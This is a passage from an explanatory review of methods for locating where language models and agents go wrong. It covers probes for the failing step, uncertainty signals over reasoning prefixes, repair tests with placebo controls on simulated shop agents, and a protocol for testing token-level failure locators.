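The probes had to beat a rule that uses only the number of steps in an attempt and always predicts the same relative position. With a setting of 0.7, it would predict step 14 in a 21-step attempt. Failing steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. A prediction within two steps of the failing step counted as correct.

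On the smaller model, a probe trained to predict the failing step was correct 46.3% of the time on average, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. On the larger model, Subhnil and colleagues tested a probe that estimates the chance of success after each step. Its two versions were correct 42.9% and 40.5% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

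These results don't prove that the internal vectors lack the information. Averaging five probes for the smaller model beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points with one training setting but showed no clear gain with the other. The labels are also noisy. If the true chance of success is 20%, eight independent continuations all fail about 17% of the time, which would make the model's position look hopeless. When the researchers relabelled 815 of the failures using a different number of continuations, 84 received a different failure type.

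Generating continuations may be a better way to find the step, but it takes more computation. A binary search came within two steps of the labelled step in 80.4% of cases, using continuations from an average of 6.6 points per attempt. The search used the same continuations that had produced the labels, so this figure is not comparable with the probes' accuracy.

### Committed and persistent failures

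Reading more of a chain of reasoning doesn't always improve detection. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tested this with 23 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated measures of uncertainty, such as entropy and the gap between the two most probable tokens, over prefixes of each response, from 128 to 2,048 tokens long. They used logistic regression to predict whether the final answer was wrong from the mean and maximum of each measure. They compared prefixes by AUPRC because failure rates ranged from 5% to 84% across experiments.

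In 14 combinations, detection worked better with a prefix than with the full text. Thoria and colleagues call these committed failures. They suggest that the model settles on a wrong approach early and that later tokens dilute the signal. In the other nine, which they call persistent failures, uncertainty remained informative throughout and the full text generally worked best.

The predictions held in 20 of 23 combinations, but the evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is weaker than that result implies. A combination counted as committed only if a prefix beat the full text, so all 14 committed combinations matched the prediction by definition. Choosing the best of several prefix lengths also makes a small advantage likely by chance, and the average gain in AUPRC across these combinations was only 0.013.

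The study calls the end of the best prefix the commitment point. This location is coarse because the researchers tried only six prefix lengths. It marks where uncertainty best predicts a wrong answer, which may not be where the model made its mistake.

### Testing a location by repair

A repair test asks whether correcting the named position makes the system succeed. Canale and Soulis used one to compare how well 13 language models diagnosed failures by agents doing office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and handling product recalls. Each model read a failed run, then chose one step and a replacement action. The researchers restored the shop to its state before that step, made the replacement and ran the original agent from there five times.

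An agent might also succeed on a second try without any correction. The test therefore includes a placebo, in which the agent's original action a_t is repeated and the agent again continues five times. The score is

ρ = (share of successes after a′) − (share of successes after a_t)

If the agent succeeds four times out of five with the replacement and once with the placebo, the score is 60 percentage points.

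The best of the 13 models averaged 51.3 points at diagnosing 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps each, and there were five that no model could repair. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step, a shortcut that works with human labels, was much less effective here and lowered its score by 17.1 points. The differences among the models were too uncertain to rank them reliably.

A successful repair doesn't always show where the original mistake was because, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, an effective correction can come later than the earliest cause. For example, an agent that overlooked a policy document at the start might still succeed if someone makes it open the document just before it pays a refund.

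The restored state must also match the original one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states in an environment where software tools fail at random. In one experiment, five copies restored from each state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not record the position in the sequence of random numbers. Saving it too made every restored run match the original. The final grade was the same in every case, so checking only whether the task succeeded would not have revealed the mismatch.

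### A test protocol

These results support the following procedure for testing a method that locates failure-causing tokens:

1. Match the lengths of failing and successful inputs, as Saghir did for whole-input scores. Also test a rule that knows only length or position, since such a rule equalled or beat every individual probe for the failing step in the Qwen3 study on average.
2. Flag the same number of tokens at random positions. A method that marks 50 tokens in a text of 1,000 will hit some bad ones by luck.
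3. Set the threshold on separate validation data, at a false-alarm rate chosen in advance. Then report precision on test data in which bad tokens are as rare as in normal use.
4. Replace the flagged tokens with ordinary alternatives that preserve the right answer, and run the model again. Do the same at the random positions, and report the difference in how many outputs become correct. Changing flagged tokens together as well as separately can reveal failures that need more than one correction.

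If replacing the flagged tokens corrects 40 of a classifier's 100 errors and replacing random tokens corrects 15, the method's choice of tokens raises the correction rate by 25 percentage points. Testing ten sets of replacements per error in each condition takes 2,000 runs, but the developer needs to do this only once for each version of the model and method.

If the system can try again, the developer should also compare this gain with the gain from an unguided retry, which a whole-input score could trigger without identifying a position. Canale and Soulis cite a study of agents in which such retries repaired only 6.9% of failures, so a method that finds the right step could repair many more. Knowing the location doesn't help a system that can only withhold its output.
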